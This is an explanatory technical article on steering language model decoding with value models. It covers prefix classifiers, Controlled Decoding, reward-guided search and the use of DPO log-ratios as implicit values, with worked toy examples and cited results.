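# Explicit and implicit value models for steering language model decoding

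## What does a value model do during decoding?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Decoding is the procedure that picks each token from the model's output. Developers who want different text usually train the model further, which changes its weights. Guided decoding leaves the weights unchanged and adds a second model, the value model, which estimates from an unfinished text how good the finished text is likely to be. The decoder then favours tokens that raise this estimate.

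Suppose an operator wants a base model (the frozen language model being steered) to continue the opening of a film review with praise for the film. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes this task among its tests, with a reward for positive continuations.

### From a prefix to the next token

At each step, the model takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage as choosing a probability distribution and then choosing a token. Its example has three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0. Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring token. Sampling exponentiates the scores, divides each result by the sum of the results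 to get probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A temperature setting divides the scores before this calculation. A temperature near zero gives greedy decoding, and a high one pushes all tokens towards equal probability (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*).

The decoder appends the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the procedure until it draws a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its next-token probabilities. Here x is the prompt, y a finished response, h a prefix, and π(y | x) the probability that a model π gives to y. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy because it is a rule for choosing the next action. A token with a high probability is a likely continuation, but not necessarily a good one.

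### What a reward model scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and returns one number, r(x, y). For the film review, the number would measure how warmly the text praises the film. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a language model with a small extra output layer so that the preferred response scores higher. The recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

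σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing.

A program can compute rewards without annotators. One experiment in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the logarithm of a response's length as the reward. For a mathematics problem, the program can base the reward on whether the final answer is correct.

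### The target distribution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring text, or on the few that tie for first place. The film reviewer would then write the same glowing review every time. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. Korbak and colleagues also list tasks, from translation to code generation, in which researchers saw fluency and diversity fall.

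The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, π_ref. This is typically the product of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good example responses to given prompts. The penalised objective for a policy π is

(average of r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses that π generates. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over those same responses of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π concentrates on texts to which π_ref gives little probability. The strength β sets the price of departure, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

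This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation in *EXACT* (2026) treats the probability of each response as a separate variable, adds a Lagrange multiplier to hold their sum at one, and sets the derivative for each variable to zero. This requires r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) to be the same for every response. Solving for π(y | x) gives the formula, which is the only maximiser because the objective is strictly concave.

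Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(x, y) / β) as the evidence. A very large β leaves the prior unchanged, and a β close to zero leads back to pure reward maximisation. Their reading also separates the target distribution, π_opt, from the method used to approach it. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, while decoding-time methods change how an existing model generates text.

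In a toy example with invented numbers, the base model is also the reference policy, and only four reviews can follow "The film was". Positive reviews get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and β is 0.5. The formula then multiplies the probability of each positive review by exp(2), about 7.39, before normalisation.

| "The film was …" | Reference probability | Reward | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
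| long and dull | 0.56 | 0 | 0.15 |
| long but gripping | 0.14 | 1 | 0.29 |
| moving throughout | 0.27 | 1 | 0.55 |
| moving at first | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 |

The share of praise rises from 41% to 84%. The two praising reviews have the same reward, so the ratio between them stays the same as under the reference policy.

### Why direct sampling fails

With only four reviews, we can list them all, add up their weights (Z is 3.62 here) and draw one. We can't do this for real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens yields about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and Z(x) sums over texts of every length. Rafailov and colleagues note that the normaliser takes a lot of computation to estimate even with a reward model, and Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call it intractable.

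The reward also arrives too late to guide the choice of each token. Mudgal and colleagues define the token-level reward as zero for every token except the one that ends the text, so a decoder has to choose between "long" and "moving" before the review is complete and can be scored.

A sampler can avoid both obstacles by writing complete drafts and judging them afterwards. Rejection sampling, which Welleck and colleagues describe in general form, can sample exactly from the target distribution when the reward has a known maximum, r_max. It keeps a draft with reward r with probability exp((r − r_max) / β) and otherwise starts again. In the toy case it keeps about half the drafts, but when praise is rare and β is small, it rejects nearly all of them.

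Best-of-N sampling, the more common choice, draws N complete responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With four drafts of the toy review, the probability that at least one praises the film is 88%. Welleck and colleagues cite an experiment in which picking the best of 1,024 responses was competitive with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward model fitted to human preferences. But the compute required grows with N, and as Mudgal and colleagues point out, the user sees nothing until every draft is complete. A large N also makes it more likely that the reward model's score overstates the quality of the selected response, a failure known as reward over-optimisation.

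### The value of a prefix

The decoder lacks a score for the unfinished text, which is called the value of the prefix, V(h). Lambert explains that a reward model rates a whole answer, while a value function estimates how much reward remains to come from a given point. In the toy case, without steering, the base model follows "long" with praise 20% of the time and "moving" with praise 90% of the time, so the values of the two prefixes are 0.2 and 0.9. The average reward when the base model continues without steering is called the base-policy value, and Mudgal and colleagues set out to learn it.

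A slightly different number, the average of exp(r / β) over the endings that the reference policy would supply, reproduces the target distribution exactly. This average is 2.28 after "long" and 6.75 after "moving". Multiplying these values by the reference probabilities of the two words, 0.7 and 0.3, and normalising gives 0.44 for "long" and 0.56 for "moving", the same totals as adding up the target probabilities in the table. Given these averages, the decoder can normalise over the candidates for the next token instead of over all possible texts.

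Taking the logarithm of each average and multiplying by β gives 0.41 for "long" and 0.95 for "moving". These are soft-optimal values, the best attainable reward from each prefix after subtracting the KL penalty. They exceed the base-policy values because they include the effect of steering to the end of the text. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) states the general rule that a token's optimal probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(change in value / β). The change is the soft-optimal value of the prefix with the token minus its value without it.

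Such a function makes aligning a frozen model a decoding problem, as *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) frames it. Decoders apply the value in two main ways. Tokenwise guidance raises or lowers the probability of each candidate token according to its value. A multiplier, the guidance strength λ, sets how much the value counts. Chunk-level search samples several short continuations, keeps those with the highest value and continues from them.

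### Where the value comes from

V(h) averages over every possible ending, so nobody can compute it exactly for real text. Researchers estimate it by training a scorer or by comparing two policies.

A scorer is an explicit value model, meaning a network that takes a prefix such as "The film was long" and outputs a number. It learns to do this from many finished reviews and their rewards. Some developers already have one from training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. PPO samples responses from the policy, raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected, and limits the size of each update. A value model trained alongside the policy estimates the expected reward. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) recommends saving that model and using it to guide decoding, because its training already prepared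 it to evaluate incomplete text.

An implicit value model is a pair of policies that provides a value without a scorer. A developer trains a reference policy on preferences or rewards to obtain a tuned policy. The value is the log-ratio, which is the log-probability of a token or text under the tuned policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. *Merge and Guide* (2025) stresses that an implicit value model is not a distinct network, since the value exists only as a difference between two language models.

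The tuned policy often comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains a policy on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy as the baseline. It doesn't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

The toy case shows why a log-ratio can stand in for a value. A perfectly tuned policy would raise the probability of "moving" from 0.30 to 0.56. Multiplying the log-ratio of that word by β gives 0.31, and the soft-optimal value rises by the same amount when the word is added, from 0.64 to 0.95. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this link for optimal policies in general. Practical decoders have to approximate. The method in *PoEM* (2026) adds weighted log-ratios from several tuned policies to the next-token scores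 of a reference policy. The paper treats this prefix-by-prefix rule as an approximation because the rule does not in general reproduce the intended distribution over whole responses.

The toy case used one model as both base model and reference policy, but the two can differ. For the film reviews, Liu and colleagues tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, and used its log-ratio to steer frozen GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The reference policy was a small model that generated none of the final text.

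## How is an explicit value model trained?

Training an explicit value model requires a target for every prefix, but only finished texts have known scores. Methods differ in where the targets come from and who wrote the texts.

### Classifying unfinished text

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to score prefixes. They wanted text with some attribute a, such as formality, from a base model that they left untouched. Bayes' rule splits the distribution they were after into two factors:

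P(next token | prefix, a) ∝ P(a | prefix + next token) · P(next token | prefix).

The base model already supplies P(next token | prefix), and the classifier supplies the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. The decoder multiplies these two probabilities for each candidate token, then normalises the results.

To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text after every token and give every prefix the label of the whole text. In the toy case, the prefix "The film was long" gets the label 1 from "The film was long but gripping" and 0 from "The film was long and dull". The classifier's best output for a prefix is therefore the share of its labels that are positive. If the reviews come from the toy base model, that share is 0.2 for "The film was long" and 0.9 for "The film was moving". Multiplying these by the base probabilities of 0.7 for "long" and 0.3 for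 "moving" and normalising gives 0.34 and 0.66. The shift is larger than in the earlier target distribution because FUDGE aims for every review to be positive and gives no weight to those that aren't.

Because the label describes the finished text, the classifier can favour tokens that help only later in the text. In one test, the decoder had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

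For the couplets and for a topic-control task, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million training texts from GPT-2 Medium, which was also the base model. The classifiers were LSTMs, an older and lighter kind of sequence network, and scored only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. A couplet succeeded if it had the right metre, rhymed and finished at the end of a sentence, so the researchers trained one classifier for each property and added up the log-probabilities. The steered model met all three conditions in 44% of 154 couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model. On the topic-control task, human raters judged 78% of the steered texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of the unsteered ones.

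Controlling formality in Spanish–English translation was a harder test because the classifier was trained on a separate set of English sentences labeled for formality, none of them generated by the translation model. When the translation model had been fine-tuned on similar conversations, steering it with the classifier raised average formality from 0.41 to 0.48, and accuracy against reference translations stayed about the same.

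*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) replaced the yes-or-no label with a score between 0 and 1, such as how toxic a comment is. It fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to predict the final score from every prefix, using squared error as the loss. Longer prefixes have more weight in the loss, which makes sense because less of the text is still unknown.

### Regressing on the final reward

Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, takes its scores from a reward function. It comes in two versions, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q. Training with CD-FUDGE goes as follows:

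1. Draw a prompt x and let the base model write a complete response y.
2. Compute the reward r(x, y).
3. Cut the response after every token and assign the same reward to each prefix.
4. Adjust the value model to reduce its squared error on those prefixes.

The loss for one response is

½ · Σₜ (V_θ(hₜ) − r(x, y))²,

where hₜ is the prompt plus the first t tokens of the response, and θ stands for the weights of the value model.

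The reward of one response is a noisy estimate of the value of its prefixes, but the noise averages out over many responses. After "The film was long", a fifth of the base model's endings earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average squared error of a prediction V is 0.2 · (V − 1)² + 0.8 · V², which equals (V − 0.2)² + 0.16. The 0.16 is the variance of the reward and doesn't depend on V, so the error is lowest when V is 0.2, the base-policy value.

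Mudgal and colleagues prove this for the general case. They define an ideal loss as the squared distance between V_θ and the true base-policy value, then show that the gradient of the CD-FUDGE loss, averaged over sampled responses, equals the gradient of the ideal loss. The key step replaces the reward of one response with the average reward over all endings of the prefix. This average equals the base-policy value only if the base model generated the endings.

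If the reviews came instead from a magazine whose critics praise 60% of the films they call long, the same loss would have its minimum at 0.6. The value model would then predict the critics' reviews correctly, but not the base model's. FUDGE's formality classifier has the same mismatch, since the translation model generated none of its training sentences. Similarly, retraining on samples from a steered model gives values for the steered model.

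Equal gradients are not enough to guarantee successful training, because the convergence theorem also assumes that the loss changes at a limited rate, that the gradients stay bounded, and that the loss has no flat spots or dips other than its true minimum. The last assumption is strong for a neural network.

### Regressing on the next prefix

CD-Q, the version that Mudgal and colleagues introduce themselves, uses the fact that the base-policy value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes one token longer. Its loss has the same form, with a different target:

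½ · Σₜ (V_θ(hₜ) − vₜ)².

While the response is unfinished, the target is vₜ = Σ_z π_ref(z | hₜ) · V_θ(hₜ, z), where the sum runs over every possible next token z. At the final token, vₜ = r(x, y). The trainer holds vₜ fixed during each update, so the prediction moves towards it.

If the value model currently gives 0.3 to "The film was long" and 0.8 to "The film was moving", the target for "The film was" is 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.45. The true value is 0.41. The target improves as the estimates for the longer prefixes improve. Training thus passes information about the reward from the end of the text back to the beginning, along with any errors in the later values.

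The two methods therefore need different training data. CD-FUDGE learns from examples how the base model continues a text, so it needs a set of that model's responses with their rewards. CD-Q uses the base model's next-token probabilities, so the responses can come from other sources. But it needs access to the base model throughout training and a value for every possible next token. The convergence theorem for CD-FUDGE doesn't cover CD-Q, although Mudgal and colleagues cite a proof for a modified version of the procedure.

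They also tested how well the two versions predict the length of finished Reddit responses, with length as the reward. CD-Q's predictions followed the actual lengths closely, while CD-FUDGE's were much noisier. Both losses use the true reward as the target for a finished response, so the difference presumably comes from training on unfinished prefixes, which updates the same weights. For these prefixes, CD-FUDGE's target is a single sampled reward, which is noisier than CD-Q's average over next tokens.

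### How much of the reward model survives?

Another check compared the two value models with the reward model. All three started from PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model. Mudgal and colleagues trained the reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) data, in which people choose the better of two assistant responses. They then trained the value models using the reward model's scores for Reddit conversations as targets. The check counted how often each model gave the higher score to the response that people preferred in 1,500 pairs of finished responses from the HH data.

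| Accuracy on | CD-Q | CD-FUDGE | Full-response reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH test set | 0.631 | 0.629 | 0.709 |
| HH training set | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.804 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so the value models' margin over chance on the test set was only about 60% of the reward model's. Finished responses are also the easy case, because there is no remaining text to predict. Mudgal and colleagues call a good result on this test necessary but not sufficient for reliable steering. They attribute the drop to noisy training data and suggest value-learning methods that handle noise better. The two versions scored almost the same, so CD-Q's cleaner length predictions did not translate into better predictions of human preferences.

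### One output or one per token

The value models of Mudgal and colleagues and of Deng and Raffel end in a scalar head, an output layer that gives one number per prefix. To compare k candidates for the next token, the decoder appends each one to the prefix and evaluates the value model k times. Deng and Raffel reduce this computation by using a network that processes text only from left to right. A new token does not change the network's internal results for earlier tokens, so the decoder can store those results and process only the candidates. For a response of m tokens, this reduces the number of tokens processed from the order of k · m² to k · m.

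A vocabulary-sized head goes further by giving one number for every token that could come next. *Merge and Guide* trains such a head with the loss

½ · Σₜ (V_θ(hₜ₋₁)[yₜ] − r(x, y))²,

where [yₜ] selects the output for the token that actually followed. The target is the final reward, as in CD-FUDGE, but the model reads the prefix without its last token and scores every possible last token in one pass. The training signal is thinner than the output suggests. Each position in a response provides a target for one token and none for the tens of thousands of others.

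*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) analyzes another limitation of the faster vocabulary-sized head. A scalar model passes the prefix and candidate token through all its layers together, whereas a vocabulary-sized head compresses the prefix into d numbers and then combines them with d numbers for each token. In a table of scores with a row for every prefix and a column for every token, each row is therefore a mixture of the same d or fewer basic patterns, however good the compression is. This means the table's rank is at most d.

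A vocabulary-sized head cannot represent some rewards exactly. Troshin and colleagues construct a case with n first names and n surnames, where the reward depends on which surname follows which first name. The known rewards force the table to have rank n, whatever the missing entries are, so a head with d smaller than n cannot reproduce it exactly.

The limit did not matter for two common tasks, avoiding toxic text and controlling sentiment, because Deng and Raffel's scalar model had learned tables of rank below d for both. Troshin and colleagues then trained a model with a vocabulary-sized head to imitate the scalar model's scores, and used it to steer GPT-2 Large and two Llama 2 models. It matched the scalar model's trade-off between control and fluency on toxicity, and did slightly better on sentiment with GPT-2 Large. Training the same head directly on the labelled texts gave slightly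 worse results. Troshin and colleagues suspect that imitation is easier because the scalar model has already averaged the conflicting labels of short prefixes.

They also handle tokens that get no target. Their head outputs a baseline score for the prefix plus an adjustment for each token, and a penalty pulls the adjustments of randomly chosen tokens towards zero. Tokens the value model has learned nothing about therefore keep roughly the probabilities the base model gave them. Removing the penalty made the text somewhat less fluent.

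Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, measured how much time a vocabulary-sized head saves. When summarizing Reddit posts, their model, FaRMA, which has such a head, needed about 53 value-model calls per response. Three methods with scalar heads, including Controlled Decoding, needed between 584 and 603, because they scored ten candidates at each step. Writing 100 summaries took 5 minutes with FaRMA, about half an hour with each of the scalar methods, and 2 minutes without steering.

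### Reward models trained only on finished responses

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the simpler approach of skipping the training on prefixes and using an ordinary reward model. This model was trained on pairs of complete responses from the HH data and reached 74.58% accuracy on held-out pairs. During decoding, the reward model scores the unfinished text with each of the ten most likely next tokens attached. The decoder multiplies this score by the guidance strength λ and adds it to the base model's score for the token.

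With a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as the base model, steering raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the steered response as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. The GPT-4 result is more informative, because the reward was measured with the same reward model that did the steering. Reward increased with λ up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suggest that strong guidance favours short-term reward over the quality of the whole text.

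Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that training does not determine such a reward model's scores for prefixes. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of finished responses. If each score is written as a sum of contributions from individual tokens, the loss fixes the sum but not the individual contributions. A reward model could therefore minimize the loss while giving 0 to every prefix and the correct score to every finished response. With this reward model, ARGS would not steer the base model until the last token.

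This proves only what the loss permits, and a trained network may behave differently. The gains in ARGS suggest that real reward models carry some useful information about prefixes. To see how much, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries and cut short the texts in three quarters of the pairs. They then compared the reward model's preferences with those of two people who chose the more promising text in each pair. Agreement was 80% for complete summaries, but 50%, 43% and 50% for summaries cut at a quarter, half and three quarters of their length. Agreement on the cut summaries was no better than chance, though each figure comes from at most ten pairs.

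Their remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on partial responses. For every length i, it cuts the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l after i tokens and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the pieces:

−log σ(r(x, y_w up to i) − r(x, y_l up to i)).

Each prefix gets the preference label of the whole response. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people would find prefixes hard to compare and that preference datasets rarely include them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, applying σ to the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response from the dataset with the first prefix is preferred to one with the second.

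### A ratio of two policies

PARGS picks the next token z after a prefix h with probability proportional to π_ref(z | h) · exp(r(h, z) / β). Rashid and colleagues find that this rule equals, up to normalisation, a ratio of two RLHF policies, whereas RLHF would produce a single policy for whole responses.

To derive the ratio, apply the penalised objective to texts of exactly i tokens, with the partial-response score as the reward. The best policy, πᵢ, gives each text a probability proportional to π_ref(text) · exp(r(text) / β). Solve the problem again for texts of i − 1 tokens to get πᵢ₋₁. Dividing the probability of the longer text under πᵢ by that of its prefix under πᵢ₋₁ leaves

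π_ref(z | h) · exp((r(h, z) − r(h)) / β),

apart from a constant. Every candidate token shares the same r(h), so this term disappears in the normalisation, and the PARGS rule remains.

For a single policy, the same division would give its next-token probabilities exactly. But πᵢ and πᵢ₋₁ generally assign different probabilities to the prefix. These probabilities would match if exp(r(h) / β) were proportional to the average of exp(r(h, z) / β) over the reference policy's next tokens. Soft-optimal values have this property, but the PARGS loss does not enforce it. Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch to keep the method workable, because computing the exact next-token probabilities of a full-response policy requires summing over all possible endings.

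### Does training on partial responses help?

Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), HH dialogues and UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. They scored the results with a separate full-response reward model. Their 2025 paper repeated the summary and dialogue tests with other base models. The table gives average rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

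| Test and base model | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | ARGS | PARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, GPT-2 Large (2024) | −0.11 | 0.32 | 1.57 | 2.36 |
| HH, Llama 2 7B (2024) | −1.42 | −1.08 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B (2024) | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| TL;DR, Llama 3.2 1B (2025) | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.56 |
| HH, Pythia 2.8B (2025) | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.63 |

PARGS scores higher than ARGS in every row, but by a large margin only in the first. On the 2024 HH dialogues, its gains over ARGS and Controlled Decoding were not statistically significant (p = 0.46 and p = 0.20). On the 2025 summaries, PARGS is ahead of ARGS by 0.10, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.19. GPT-4 rated PARGS above ARGS in 73% of the 2024 summaries and 49% of the dialogues, and rated them equal in another 11% of the dialogues.

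The results in the Controlled Decoding column don't fit the theory. Controlled Decoding trains on prefixes, but it trails ARGS in every comparison, even though the reward model ARGS uses was not trained on them. Training on prefixes is evidently not enough if the resulting scores are weak, and the accuracy check by Mudgal and colleagues points to the same problem.

The 2025 paper also finds a flaw in PARGS itself. The score PARGS gives a prefix depends on how often the dataset's responses continue it badly. Suppose the best response to a prompt and two bad ones all begin with prefix A, and each is compared with the same mediocre response, which begins with prefix B. Prefix A wins one of the three comparisons, so PARGS scores it below B, even though only A can lead to the best response.

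Controlled Decoding has a similar weakness, except that its values depend on the base model rather than the dataset. If the base model's continuations of A earn a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and its continuations of B always earn 4, then A gets a value of 0 and B a value of 4. Preferring B is correct if the base model finishes the text alone, but not if the decoder can keep steering towards the reward of 6.

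FaRMA therefore aims to score each prefix by its best possible ending. Its training alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses and the loss

½ · (V_θ(h) − max_z V_θ(h, z))²,

which ties the value of a prefix to that of its best next token. The vocabulary-sized head makes this affordable, since a scalar model would need one evaluation for every token in the vocabulary. FaRMA reached average rewards of 2.05 on the 2025 summaries and 1.80 on the dialogues, ahead of PARGS on both, though within the margin of error on the dialogues. The guarantee that it never undervalues the best prefix assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the maximum also covers tokens that never followed the prefix in training, and a single overestimate among them can inflate the value.

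## How does the difference between two policies become a value?

In the toy case, β times the log-ratio of "moving" matched the rise in soft-optimal value. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues use two equations and one substitution to show that this holds for every token of an optimal policy.

### The log-ratio of one token

Take a prefix h and a candidate next token z. V(h) is the soft-optimal value of the prefix, counting only the reward still to come. Q(h, z) is the corresponding total for a policy that picks z next and then continues optimally. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy is

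π_opt(z | h) = exp((Q(h, z) − V(h)) / β).

Tokens with a higher Q get more probability, and a small β exaggerates the differences. Subtracting V(h) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β · log π_opt(z | h) = Q(h, z) − V(h).

The other equation, known as the Bellman equation, splits Q into what the policy gets now and what it can get later:

Q(h, z) = r(h, z) + β · log π_ref(z | h) + V(h, z).

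Here r(h, z) is the reward for the token, and V(h, z) is the value of the prefix with z added, which is zero once the response has ended because no reward remains. The middle term penalizes tokens that have low probability under the reference policy. The exponential form of the optimal policy already accounts for the rest of the KL penalty.

Putting the Bellman equation into the line above it and moving the reference term to the left gives

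β · log(π_opt(z | h) / π_ref(z | h)) = r(h, z) + V(h, z) − V(h).

The left side is β times the log-ratio, and the right side is the token's reward plus the change in soft-optimal value. Reinforcement learning researchers call the right side an advantage, because it measures how much better or worse the policy's prospects are after the choice. The word "moving" has no reward of its own, so its 0.31 is entirely a rise in value.

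### The running sum

When the reward arrives only with the last token, the log-ratio of each earlier token, multiplied by β, equals the change in value at that token. Over three such tokens, the changes add up to (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂), which equals V₃ − V₀ because the intermediate values cancel. For a prefix of any length, the sum is therefore the value of the prefix minus the value of the prompt. For a finished response, it is r(x, y) − V(x).

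The table works this out for the toy case, treating each ending as one token.

| "The film was …" | First word | Ending | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| long and dull | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.64 |
| long but gripping | −0.23 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| moving throughout | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| moving at first | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.64 |

Adding the prompt's value of 0.64 to the sums gives back the rewards of 0 and 1. We can ignore this constant when we compare responses to the same prompt, but not when we compare across prompts. We can't tell from the sums alone which of two prompts is likely to lead to a better response.

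The ending "but gripping" scores 0.59 and "throughout" scores 0.05, although both complete a review with a reward of 1. Praise was already likely after "moving", so "throughout" changed little. A decoder that chooses between tokens after the same prefix can use their individual log-ratios, because V(h) is the same for all of them. A search that compares different prefixes needs the running sums of the log-ratios.

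A token with a log-ratio of zero is better than the reference policy's average choice. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log-ratio, over tokens drawn from the reference policy, is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the policies differ. After "The film was", the average is 0.7 · (−0.23) + 0.3 · 0.31, or about −0.07. The same result explains why, when developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, the log-ratios of those responses tend to fall during DPO, even as their margin over the log-ratios of the rejected responses grows.

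### How DPO trains the values

In each of DPO's training pairs, annotators preferred a response y_w to a response y_l. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that preference depends on r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). The running sum lets us replace each reward with V(x) plus β times the log-ratio of the response. Both responses answer the same prompt, so V(x) cancels, and the loss is

−log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

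This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with a log-ratio in place of the scorer's output. For the reviews "moving throughout" and "long and dull", the optimal policy gives a difference of 0.36 − (−0.64) = 1, which equals the true difference in reward. A difference of 1 corresponds to judges preferring the first review 73% of the time.

The loss produces scores for individual tokens even though the annotators never mark them. Rashid and colleagues objected that ordinary reward models can minimise the same kind of loss while giving 0 to every prefix. A policy can't do this, because the probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that begin with it. If the tuned policy gives 0.55 to "moving throughout" and 0.01 to "moving at first", it must give 0.56 to "moving". Correct probabilities for whole responses therefore determine the log-ratio for each token.

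The model learns token scores by comparing many pairs of responses. If two responses begin with the same tokens, the log-ratios of those tokens cancel in the loss, and the update acts only on what follows. The shared tokens get their scores from other pairs, where they appear in only one of the responses. A token that mostly appears in preferred responses gains probability, while one that appears equally often on both sides is raised in some pairs and lowered in others. With limited data, many tokens will have few informative comparisons.

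Even with perfect training, we could not tell which words the annotators liked. A reward of 1 at the end of a review produces the same preferences as a reward that gives part of the 1 early, when the text reaches a promising prefix, and subtracts that part later. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every token-level reward has such an equivalent that is exactly a log-ratio, and this is the one DPO recovers. "Moving" therefore gets a positive score for making praise more likely, even though the reviewer could still write "at first" next.

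### Do the scores pick out the right words?

To check how DPO assigns credit to tokens, Rafailov and colleagues trained the language model Pythia 2.8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant who had named a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. The two errors stood out, while the scores of the other words hardly changed. The model still identified the second error with the first already in its context.

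In two further examples, the log-ratios picked out a "busted knee" that the researchers had added to a runner's story and an "iPhone" in a post about video cameras. The check covers three examples and has no error count. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as qualitative and ask for a larger study.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, give an example in which DPO log-ratios scored tokens poorly. In two solutions to a school maths problem, one right and one wrong, the log-ratios gave high scores to line breaks but not to important amounts such as "$7" and "$133". They attribute this to the policy, which can be confident about a wrong token if imperfectly trained, and to the reference policy, which adds uncertainty that can produce extreme ratios. They propose training a separate model that scores tokens and doesn't have to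 generate text. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that DPO's token scores were imprecise, while a modified version of DPO gave more credit to decisive words such as "descending order" and penalised wrong ones more clearly.

Researchers may disagree partly because they measure token scores at different points in training. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked the scores through a DPO run and found that the highest-scoring tokens early in training were often not the highest-scoring at the end. They suggest that the noise reported in earlier work reflects unfinished training. Their measurements also support the concern about the reference policy. When it spreads its probability over many tokens, a small change in the tuned policy can change the log-ratio a lot. The reference policy's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.86 with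 the variance of the scores across later checkpoints.

Zhao and colleagues used this finding to weight tokens during training, giving more influence to tokens with large scores and less to tokens with unreliable scores. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 40.8% for DPO to 50.6%, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. The weights evidently carry useful information, but these mixed results don't show how accurate the token scores are.

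### Other ways to train the tuned policy

The derivation doesn't depend on DPO. PPO maximises the same penalised reward, so a PPO policy and the policy it started from also supply a log-ratio, as does any other form of preference tuning. How well the log-ratio works as a value depends on how close the tuned policy comes to the optimum for the developer's intended reward.

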